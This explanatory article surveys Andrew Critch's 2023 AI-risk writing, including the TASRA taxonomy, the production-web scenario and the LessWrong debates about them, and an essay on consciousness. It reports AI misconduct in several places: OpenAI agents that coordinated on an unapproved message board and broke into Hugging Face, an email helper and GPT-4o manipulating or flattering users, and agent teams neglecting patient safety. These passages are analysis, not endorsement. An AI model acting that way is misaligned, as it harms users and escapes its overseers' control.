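# Andrew Critch's 2023 Writing on AI Risk: the TASRA Paper and the LessWrong Essays

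## What did Andrew Critch think the danger from AI was in 2023?

Andrew Critch is a mathematician who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a paper that sorts the ways AI could harm whole societies, and he also wrote a series of essays for the online forum LessWrong. He most feared that people would hand their economy over, company by company, to AI systems that each did roughly what their owners asked, and that humanity would then lose control of that economy and die out.

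Critch earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, on applications of algebraic geometry to machine learning. He later worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. He was the first full-time employee of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he works about one day a week, according to his LessWrong profile. He also runs the company Encultured AI. He says his worry began in 2010, when the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng came to Berkeley and convinced him that people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human mind, within Critch's lifetime. Russell, also at CHAI, co-wrote a standard university textbook on AI.

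Extinction from AI had just become a subject of public discussion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Critch signed it early. At the end of May, leading scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Russell (2023) quoted that statement in the opening lines of *TASRA*, then complained that most research on such risks had looked at one misaligned system at a time, meaning an AI whose aims differ from those of its users or makers.

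### The essays and their scores

LessWrong is a public forum on rationality and AI risk. Readers vote on posts, established users' votes count for more, and the total, called points or karma, appears beside the title. The site also holds an annual review to pick out posts of lasting value. Under the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a post needs two positive votes to enter the discussion and at least one written review to reach the final ballot, where a strong vote uses up disproportionately more of a voter's allotment than a weak one. Users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. In the final vote, 408 people took part, and the site chose the top 50 posts for display.

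Critch's main posts of the year stood as follows on 16 June 2026. Scores change, since readers can still vote.

| Post | Date (2023) | Points | Comments | Place in the 2023 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem | 5 February | 136 | 34 | 70th |
| Payor's Lemma in Natural Language | 2 March | 69 | 0 | not listed |
| Acausal normalcy | 3 March | 203 | 40 | 52nd |
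| GPT can write Quines now (GPT-4) | 14 March | 112 | 30 | not listed |
| My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety | 24 May | 268 | 39 | not listed |
| TASRA | 13 June | 64 | 1 | not listed |
| Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term | 10 July | 218 | 60 | 82nd |

The February post and the first two March posts are about cooperation between parties who reason about one another, and the July essay is about the word "consciousness". In the post on quines, Critch reports that GPT-4 could write a program that prints its own source code.

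The paper with Russell drew a single comment. LessWrong readers had already argued at length about its central scenario after Critch posted a long essay on 31 March 2021, and most of the serious criticism is in that thread.

### The production web

In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch told several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. A "multipolar" world has many powerful AI systems or institutions, unlike a "unipolar" world, where one dominates.

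In the main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms use it to build "management assistants", and managers discover that the assistants can direct staff for them. Companies that automate their decisions negotiate and deliver faster than those that don't, which fall behind. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because a partner who works at human speed slows every deal. Eventually firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, supply each other with everything they need. Critch calls this closed loop a production web.

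For a long time people benefit from it. Goods are cheap, and those who lose their jobs leave with generous payments. But regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards cannot tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. People then run out of arable land, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need.

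Critch then told several variations of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves, whereas in the first story companies stopped using them. A faster version, with autonomous trading organisations in place of ordinary companies, takes only a couple of years. His point was that every version ends the same way. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competitive pressure similarly keeps the economy on course, whichever company takes the next step. Making particular AI systems safe doesn't remove that pressure, so Critch wanted work on reducing it as well.

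Critch and Russell retold the story in 2023 as an example of harm for which no single institution is primarily responsible. In the 2021 version each company was, loosely, "maximizing production", but now each pursues a blend of profit, size, market share and status that its software learned by imitating human business leaders. The ending is also more open. In the best case, people manage a shutdown and live through decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. In the worst, war breaks out between humanity and the automated companies, or people die before they can organise a defence.

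The real cases the two offer as support cover only parts of the story. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted to wipe more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No one had intended this, but people were able to reverse the damage. People also created the oil industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate. Neither case shows an economy that has stopped needing people, so the argument for that step rests only on the story.

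### Would obedient AI prevent it?

The obvious objection is that an AI that really did what its owners wanted would not help to kill them. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised it in the 2021 comments, arguing that the management assistants in the story had failed their own users, which is ordinary misalignment. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued the point at greater length. He asked why a company run by a loyal AI would stop benefiting its shareholders, and why an automated chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading.

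Critch illustrated the danger with the example of a company board and an automated chief executive that always obeys it. At first the two hold regular check-ins to keep the software's decisions close to what the board wants. But the check-ins take time and rivals are dropping theirs, so the board tells the software to go ahead without them, even if it warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes. Every board would prefer that all of them stopped doing this, but they have no agreement that would make it possible.

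Christiano thought this was a textbook case of misalignment. In his view, alignment research exists to prevent systems from keeping their owners content from day to day while drifting away from what the owners really want. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that even nearly perfect alignment may be far from enough, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies only if small errors accumulate, and a system that sought correction might remove them as it went.

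Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. If it means faithful to the owner's deepest interests, no production web of aligned companies can kill the owners, but one might if it means only good enough that the owner keeps the system running. In practice, the danger depends on which standard companies insist on before they deploy, and Critch expected the lower one.

Christiano also doubted that the pressure was strong enough. He estimated that if the average actor saves 99% of its income, one that saves 95% loses about half its share of the world while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third, which helps his case.) So people who spend a little on staying alive should not lose out quickly. Critch's reply, the weakest part of his account, was that the parts of each society devoted to growth would copy and cooperate with one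 another more easily than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked for a concrete example, such as why Chinese and American manufacturers would share their methods when each could profit by selling them, but Critch did not give one that satisfied him.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued that governments could force a slowdown, since a handful of states control most of the world's economy and honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were about to die. A later reviewer on the site called the essay one of the most important ever written on the subject, but thought it assumed too efficient an economy, since large firms can survive for years without making the most profitable change.

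Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that the story is plausible only if both alignment and coordination fail. Critch agreed. His remaining disagreement with his critics was mostly about where the next researcher would do more good. He thought companies had their own reasons to make AI obey, and that too few people worked on how those companies and their governments could strike bargains.

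### Gradual disempowerment

Four years later, in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions lose their reasons to serve people. For example, a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. In the longer version, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they add that this could happen without any single transformative advance, whereas Critch's story opens with a breakthrough. The argument partly weakens the case for Shulman's confidence in governments, but leaders who no longer need voters still want to survive.

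*Gradual Disempowerment* also drew old objections. On LessWrong, a commenter asked how the shareholders had lost their purchasing power, a question close to one Christiano had asked in 2021. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding the power, which is a different danger from everyone losing it. One reply was that the claim about misaligned AI holds only if "misaligned" includes systems that do what their developers want and approve.

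Commenting on another LessWrong post, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said the crux was whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together. If each side in an arms race had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, they might end the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The author was not certain which. A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while it displaces people. The production web makes the same assumption, since its companies keep upgrading their software through an enormous upheaval in the job market.

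### The priorities of May 2023

Critch set out his own position in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, where "x-safety" means protection against extinction. He said he wrote it as a list because no one could remember views that didn't match a particular camp.

He supported a pause in the development of superintelligence through agreements between people, companies and states. He was also, on balance, a fan of OpenAI. He thought the company had given the public something concrete to argue about by releasing useful but visibly fallible products, and that it had behaved as it said it would. He thought critics attacked OpenAI because its products and statements were public, and that these attacks would teach other companies to keep quiet. But he wanted regulators to ban Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from training large models and from deploying AI at scale, and he wanted more responsible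 investors to buy OpenAI back from it.

Critch disagreed with many of his colleagues, who treated bias, unfairness and unemployment as distractions from extinction. He held that an increasingly divided society cannot act together against any large threat, so he saw addressing these problems as part of preventing extinction. The production web helps to explain this view, because escaping it requires a collective decision, which a divided public is less able to make. He opposed "pivotal acts", in which one powerful group takes drastic steps on everyone's behalf to secure the world against dangerous AI, because he expected such planning by powerful groups to raise the risk in most cases. He called empathy between the camps the most important and neglected issue. He regretted not speaking up when, in his view, safety advocates were rude to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whose public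 arguments he thought had since become worse.

Critch also wrote in the essay that he expected AGI within ten years, followed by a gradual loss of control over the world economy that would kill everyone through some mix of pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict. He put the probability of this kind of multipolar outcome at about 50%, and of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15% to 25%. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and at under 10% without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI.

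These figures fit together, with some room left over. Survival at 20% means extinction at 80%. The two AI scenarios account for 65% to 75%, if they do not overlap, which leaves 5% to 15% for everything else. The figures also imply a minimum chance of adequate regulation, which Critch called only "small". Write *r* for that chance, *s* for the chance of survival with such regulation and *u* for the chance without it. Then

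*rs* + (1 − *r*)*u* = 0.20, so *r* = (0.20 − *u*) / (*s* − *u*).

Critch's estimates imply that he was more hopeful about regulation than his tone suggests. If good regulation guaranteed survival (*s* = 1) and the chance of survival without it (*u*) were at its ceiling of 0.10, the chance of getting good regulation (*r*) would be 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. A lower *u* would make *r* higher. If good regulation gave only even odds of survival, *r* would have to be at least 25%.

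He gave no model for these estimates, which had risen since the 2021 thread. There he gave at least 10% to a race between cultures that ends in extinction this century, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. The events do not exactly match those of 2023, and the 10% was a lower bound, but the rise is still large. He explained part of it, saying that he had raised his estimate for a single rogue AI from 10–15% because of Microsoft's recent conduct.

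### How readers answered

Most of the argument in the comments on the essay was about OpenAI. One commenter conceded that critics might be singling the company out, but found it odd to go easy on OpenAI and hard on Microsoft. OpenAI had made Microsoft's actions possible by choosing it as a partner, and the commenter thought the consequences had been fairly predictable. Another argued that if flawed products alert the public, as Critch reasoned, then Microsoft should get more credit, because its Bing chatbot misbehaved more openly than ChatGPT. The reply was that a company that tries hard and fails is more alarming than one that barely tries.

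Others asked what would have happened without OpenAI. If progress depends mainly on cheaper computing, early products give useful warning and take away little time to prepare. If it depends on new ideas, OpenAI brought the danger closer, and one commenter guessed that it had used up three to seven years of possible preparation. Someone replied that those years were worth less than they seemed, because research done before anyone had seen large language models would mostly have been wasted. Neither side had a way to measure this. The complaint about the partnership is stronger because it concerns a choice OpenAI made and doesn't require guessing what would have happened otherwise.

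Another commenter asked how Critch could feel good about democratic processes that he thought had an 80% chance of ending in extinction. He answered that the alternatives were worse, even in their risk of extinction. When asked how humanity might succeed, he said he had no account of how it would. His best guess was worldwide limits on computing power, with records and audits, alongside a technical safety plan by the researcher David Dalrymple.

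### Hostility, three years on

Critch returned to the tone of the debate in March 2026 with *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*. He argues that people who keep announcing that two groups are enemies make them more likely to become enemies, even when the announcement is sincere. Each side then expects bad faith and stops looking for terms that would suit both. He does not object to conflict itself, since parties in conflict may still be looking for a settlement. By that distinction, his earlier call for sanctions on Microsoft need not count as enmity.

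Critch's public example was a message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, told the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch did not believe they would. He was more bothered that hardly anyone had asked whether it was wise to say this to a military leader.

Readers disagreed about the post. Several replied that enmity is often one-sided, and that a group which fails to recognise an enemy is worse off for being polite. One wrote that no compromise is possible with people building something likely to destroy humanity, and others answered that calling developers murderers would only harden their position. The objection most relevant to Critch's own programme came from a commenter who pointed to the bad relations between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Policymakers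 draw up plans that assume the two companies can cooperate. If the companies' leaders cannot stand each other, policymakers need to know, and a norm against saying so would leave them relying on a false assumption.

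## How does TASRA sort the risks, and does the sorting work?

The production web is one of seven stories in *TASRA*, whose title stands for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". The others describe quite different disasters, and Critch and Russell sort them all by who is accountable. They use "societal-scale" to mean harm to a whole society, such as damage to its financial system, and also harm to individuals when it is widespread enough.

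Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineering. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from the event they want to prevent and divide up the ways it could happen, for instance by whether a certain part is working. If every division covers all the possibilities, the finished list does too. Critch and Russell start from societal-scale harm caused by AI and divide it up with five yes-or-no questions about whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

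| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Go on |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Go on |
| Do the creators expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Go on |
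| Do the creators intend for the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Go on |
| Are the creators primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

Critch and Russell admit that a taxonomy can easily cover every case, and that doing so proves little. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover all of them without teaching anyone anything. Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions, so the remedies matter as much as the types.

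### Harm without a plan

Diffusion of responsibility covers cases like the flash crash of 2010. In the story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year, and innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work. Some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and it points them to the unemployed. News of the arrests feeds back into the predictions, making it even harder for these people to get a job.

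Critch and Russell propose that governments regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. A shopper can't detect a trace of lead in a meal, but many such meals can damage a population's mental health, so a regulator has to do the testing. The comparison is imperfect because lead is harmful no matter who else eats it, while much of the hiring algorithm's damage comes from the police using it too. A test of the algorithm alone could miss that damage. Critch and Russell therefore also want some institution to monitor how algorithms interact across the world, with companies reporting their use of computing power. They leave open whether this should be a government agency, an international organisation, a professional body or the public at large.

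An AI system can also have one clear maker who never expected it to matter much. In the story "Indulging Advice Bot", a chatbot for people under stress does well in a six-month trial, and its makers put a free version online. Soon more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress. When a whole group of friends gets this advice, leaving college or a job begins to seem normal, and many of them leave. The trial missed this effect because it included no groups of friends.

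Critch and Russell propose making software behave more cautiously the more copies of it are running. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park does no harm, but a million copies giving the same advice would ruin the park for everyone. Each copy would need at least a rough estimate of how many others are running. This remedy would not have helped in the story, where people can run the bot offline. Critch and Russell also suggest that systems predict and avoid large effects outside their own field, such as a rise in unemployment, but concede that researchers had barely tried such methods in real settings.

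Harm that is "worse than expected" comes from products whose makers meant them to have a large, beneficial effect. In TASRA's example, a technology company gives its billion users an email helper that drafts replies and privately explains the reasons for them. The helper learns from whether people send its drafts. Users send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous, for example by warning that a friend might be jealous or offended. Over several years, the helper teaches a large part of the population to keep secrets and take offence.

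The paper's technical answer here is the assistance game, a way of designing an AI to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from what the person does. Such a system has a reason not to deceive its user, since deception would make the user's behavior less reliable evidence of those preferences. Critch and Russell note that designers can specify the game wrongly, and that the simplest version doesn't account for the technology changing what people want. They also note that the game has only two players, while a realistic version needs at least four: the system, its makers, its users and the rest of society.

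Something close to the email story happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. So training on approval can produce behaviour the maker did not want. But users noticed the flattery almost at once, whereas the story depends on a harm that nobody notices for years.

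### Harm that the makers foresee

In the story for willful indifference, a firm called X-corp automatically tries out changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The software learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. The email helper had much the same fault, but here some employees notice it and complain, and the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One employee arranges an outside audit. No rule requires X-corp to make its software intelligible, and the auditors, who cannot understand it, find no fault.

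The two stories are the best argument for sorting by accountability, because the email company needed to measure how its users felt, while X-corp already has a warning and needs someone to compel it to act. Critch and Russell therefore propose professional codes, laws, regular checks on how a company affects its users, and AI systems whose decisions people can follow, so that managers and auditors have less excuse for ignoring harm.

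TASRA gives no stories for the two kinds of weaponization. Critch and Russell think it is enough to imagine a criminal loading a delivery drone with explosives. As a defence, they suggest program obfuscation, which scrambles software so that it still works but outsiders cannot take it apart and remove a built-in safety check. They acknowledge that the mathematically rigorous form was too slow to be practical. Obfuscation would also do nothing against criminals who can build their own system.

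Powerful states are in that position, so the proposals for them address the reasons for going to war. One is to train AI mediators, starting with a cooperative video game. Alice can see the goal, Bob has the controller, and an assistant suggests messages that Alice can send without penalty. The team loses points if she writes her own. In a later version, Alice and Bob have separate goals, and the assistant can offer them contracts. Another proposal is for rivals to share control of a powerful system under agreed rules. One difficulty, familiar from betting, is that when two parties hold different beliefs, a deal can look good to both and still be bad for one of them.

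Critch and Russell call this work a long shot. Another of their stories, "The Corrupt Mediator", is a further reason for caution. In it, governments come to rely on mediation software that settles small disputes while making their agreements more and more complicated, until trade declines and wars become more frequent.

### Does every harm have exactly one place?

Each question allows only yes or no, so every case is assigned a type. But the last five types all assume one group of creators with definite expectations. All other cases fall under diffusion of responsibility, which Critch and Russell call a hedge in case the other five do not cover everything. The scheme is exhaustive largely because of this catch-all type. This is a serious drawback, since Critch thought extinction would most likely come from many systems and institutions interacting, and the scheme does not divide those cases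 any further.

Each case can also reach only one endpoint of the tree, so in principle the types exclude one another. In practice, the classification depends heavily on who counts as a creator. In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", identifiable scientists created and released the algorithm. If they are accountable for creating it, the story belongs under "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected". Responsibility is diffuse in how employers and the police use the algorithm, but none of the five questions is about users.

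Weaponization has the same problem. The company that built the delivery drone meant no harm, so the questions do not lead to criminal weaponization unless the criminal who modified the drone also counts as a creator. A real example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public provoked into posting abuse in 2016. In a footnote, Critch and Russell place it under "worse than expected" or perhaps under criminal weaponization.

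The sorting is also harder when intentions are disputed, because people within a company expect different things. Some of X-corp's employees foresaw harm, and OpenAI said some of its testers had found the flattering model slightly off before release. It is unclear how many people must be worried, or how senior they must be, before "the creators" count as expecting a substantial risk. The label "willful indifference" can also be unfair. Executives of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If they believed their own products carried such a risk, took every precaution and failed, the questions would still put them in the same category as X-corp.

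Critch and Russell report that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted risks in 2015 by whether they arise intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment, and by whether they arise before or after deployment. They objected that this presumes a creator with a single intention, which may not exist when several systems interact. The objection is fair, though they group all such cases together. Yampolskiy's question about timing has a practical use that their own questions lack, because testing before release can't catch a fault that appears only afterwards.

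Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used four categories in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. These overlap, since a race can make an organisation careless, but rogue AI, meaning a system that escapes human control, has its own category. *TASRA* instead classifies such a system by what its makers expected, without considering the system's aims.

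Critch and Tsimerman (2025) later filled this gap in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort these events by whether there was an intention to kill and, if so, whether it lay with states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. A rule removes the overlap by placing any event that fits several categories in the earliest one on the list. But the new scheme puts all unintended killing into one category, so it no longer separates makers who knew the danger from those who did not.

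### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents coordinated on a message board that the company had not approved, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

A break-in at one company may be too small to count as societal-scale harm. If it does count, diffusion of responsibility is a poor fit, because a single company ran the agents. If OpenAI assumed that a test would have no effect outside its own computers, the case resembles a laboratory leak, which Critch and Russell give as an example of "bigger than expected". If OpenAI foresaw a large impact from these models but no serious danger, the break-in was "worse than expected".

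California's government takes a harsher view. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit in November that accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, which is close to TASRA's category of willful indifference. The Straits Times reported in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety and called the attack one of "80 known incidents". An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

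That reply may help OpenAI less than it seems to. If the laboratories had identified the problem before July, OpenAI presumably knew of it too, which makes it harder to argue that the danger was unexpected. Any of the 80 incidents that came earlier would weaken that argument in the same way. Critch and Russell's questions show that the dispute is about what OpenAI expected when it ran the test, but they cannot settle the case.

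### Responsibility in teams of agents

Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents neglect shared problems when they work in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

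Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

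Members of a team were less likely to test the finished sepsis software on real data, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the news task much less well, consistently accounting for part of the gap for only one model. The evidence is also weaker because the AI model that was used to identify the behaviours from transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In addition, all the models came from Anthropic.

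Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work.

Srinivasan and colleagues call what they found diffusion of responsibility, but Critch and Russell use the term differently. Nine agents on one project still have one owner, so if their software killed patients, the hospital or the developer would be accountable, and the case would fall under one of the other types.

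*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the situation in *TASRA* by giving each user a separate agent. It compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in which users competed for something limited, such as computing time or clinic appointments. In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything also fell as teams grew, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

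Separate agents did not always have to do worse than a single agent. At the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the computing scenarios, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they had a leader instructed to put the most valuable jobs first. When assistants were placing group orders, blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages helped.

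All these remedies require someone with authority over the whole group. The experimenters had it, and a company has it over its own agents. Rival companies have no such authority above them unless a government provides it, and Paliskara and colleagues note that people cannot count on a team leader in systems that arise on their own. Their results support Critch and Russell's demand for oversight of interactions between companies, but do not show that competition would lead companies to do without people, which is the disputed step in the production web.

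### What became of the paper

When Critch announced *TASRA* on LessWrong, he wrote that many of its ideas would not be new to readers there, which may be why they said so little about it. He hoped to persuade the wider world that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to find risks.

Later classifications cite *TASRA* without adopting its tree. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled by MIT researchers, includes the paper among its sources and has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). Its compilers instead based their division by subject on a Google DeepMind taxonomy of language-model risks. They also sort risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These three questions are closer to Yampolskiy's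 than to Critch and Russell's, and they count AI itself as a possible cause.

Researchers on multi-agent systems have begun to separate the cases that *TASRA* groups together. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' summary, Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The production web is closest to collusion because its companies trade smoothly with one another at humanity's expense, though no one in the story conspires.

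*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) calls *TASRA* "a complex 6-level taxonomy", which is a little harsh because *TASRA* sorts risks with just five yes-or-no questions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a guide for people who audit AI systems, makes the more serious objection that the MIT collection, though broad, does not show how to measure any of the risks in it. The same is true of *TASRA*. An auditor at X-corp would learn from it why the company needs watching, but would still have to work out how to tell whether the company's users were being harmed.

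## Do people mean different things by “consciousness”?

A month after announcing *TASRA*, Critch wrote about the word “consciousness”, which he expected people to argue over as AI improved. Some people will want to protect AI systems because they think the systems are conscious, and others will fear them for the same reason. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, Critch (2023) argued that people in these debates often mean different things by the word without knowing it.

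Critch made two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people use "consciousness" for many different mental processes. The second is that large groups can unite around the word because nearly everyone values whatever they mean by it, and that these groups tend to resist attempts to clarify its meaning. He called such a group a conflationary alliance, because it depends on conflating several ideas. He supported the first claim with interviews, but the second only with invented conversations and his own intuition.

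### Thirty conversations

Between 2008 and 2018, mostly while he was a doctoral student, Critch sought out people who were already talking about consciousness at academic gatherings. Most were academics in cognitive science, AI, machine learning or mathematics. He did not tell them he was interviewing them.

Critch began by asking, "Are you conscious?" About three people said no or that they didn't know, and he left them out. He asked the rest how they could tell, and they said they just could. He then asked them to pay attention to whatever they were detecting and describe it. If they called it "awareness" or "experience", he asked instead for its parts and processes, in enough detail to help him write a program that could check for it in another mind. He often had to push back two to five times. Most conversations lasted one to three hours.

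Critch remembered about 30 conversations and 17 different answers, none of which came from more than about three people. He listed the answers without grouping them, but they fall into roughly six themes.

| Theme | Answers, with the approximate number of people |
|---|---|
| The mind observing itself | introspection (3), perceiving one's own perception (2), awareness of awareness (2), remembering how one stored one's memories (1) |
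| Feelings | complex emotions experienced as a whole (2), distinct bodily feelings such as hunger (2), pleasure and pain (2) |
| The self as one separate thing | experience forming a coherent whole (2), noticing that one's mind is unique (2), sensing which thoughts are one's own (1) |
| Meaning | a sense of purpose (3), feeling that words and images refer to real things (2) |
| The body | sensing where one's limbs are (2), feeling that one's mind sits behind the eyes (1 or 2), balance (1) |
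| Wakefulness | being awake (2), being alert (2) |

Two people picked at random from this list would have given the same answer only about 3% of the time, and answers on the same theme about 15% of the time, so the variety doesn't come just from dividing the answers too finely. Everyone, except possibly the person who named balance, said they valued what they described. Critch told most of them what others had said, and more than 80% seemed surprised.

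He acknowledged that the study was weak. He took few notes, had no second observer and could not remember who gave which answer. He also suspected that he remembered an answer more easily if several people had given it, in which case the real variety was even greater. About a fifth of the people felt unable to look inward, so he had them practise on other things, such as how their body felt, and this may have biased some of them towards answers about the body.

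### How an alliance could form around a word

Suppose one person values the ability to feel pain and another values the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts. They can form an alliance around the claim that "conscious beings deserve protection", but if someone replaced "conscious" with either definition, one of them might drop out. Their misunderstanding therefore makes the alliance larger, and the alliance will tend to last longer if its members avoid clarifying the word. Critch thought they might do this deliberately or simply out of habit.

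In one of Critch's invented conversations, Alice is eating a pork chop when Bob objects that pigs are conscious and can suffer. Alice replies that scientists do not agree on what consciousness is and that she believes only humans have it, and she keeps eating. Bob had told her he was worried about suffering, but the vaguer word "conscious" let her avoid considering whether pigs suffer.

But people make excuses about clear words too. One commenter argued that anyone who wants to dodge a question will find a way, and that a shared word at least gives Bob a chance to explain what he means. Critch also wrote that a lasting conflationary alliance must resist clarification "tautologically" (by definition). This describes such an alliance but doesn't show that one exists. His interviews are slight evidence against one, since most people spent hours trying to clarify the word with him. However, they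 were curious academics with nothing at stake, unlike Alice, who was defending her meal.

Raemon, who selected the essay for special attention on LessWrong, liked the interviews but did not think the second half argued well that the alliance exists. He said the idea seemed likely to him as soon as Critch pointed it out, but that the argument would not otherwise have convinced him.

### The refrigerator objection

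The most important criticism of the interviews came from a commenter called Paradiddle, who argued that Critch had ruled out the best answers. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal consciousness" for the fact that there is something it is like to taste coffee or feel a headache. People usually use "awareness" and "experience" to refer to this fact without assuming a theory of how it comes about. When Critch asked for parts and processes instead, people had to offer theories, which unsurprisingly differed.

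Another reader replied that Critch had only done what LessWrong users often recommend, which is to ban a disputed word and make people say what they mean. Paradiddle answered with the example of a refrigerator. Most people could describe one without using the word, as a cupboard that keeps food cold. If they had to describe its moving parts, their answers would vary widely and many would be wrong, but they would all still be talking about the same appliance.

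Matthew Barnett, another commenter, was surprised that none of the 17 answers focused on phenomenal consciousness. He wondered whether some people had mentioned it and Critch had translated their words into something more concrete. One answer partly supports this suspicion. It begins "It's like something to be me", which is close to the phrase philosophers use for phenomenal consciousness, but Critch classified it as noticing that one's mind is unique.

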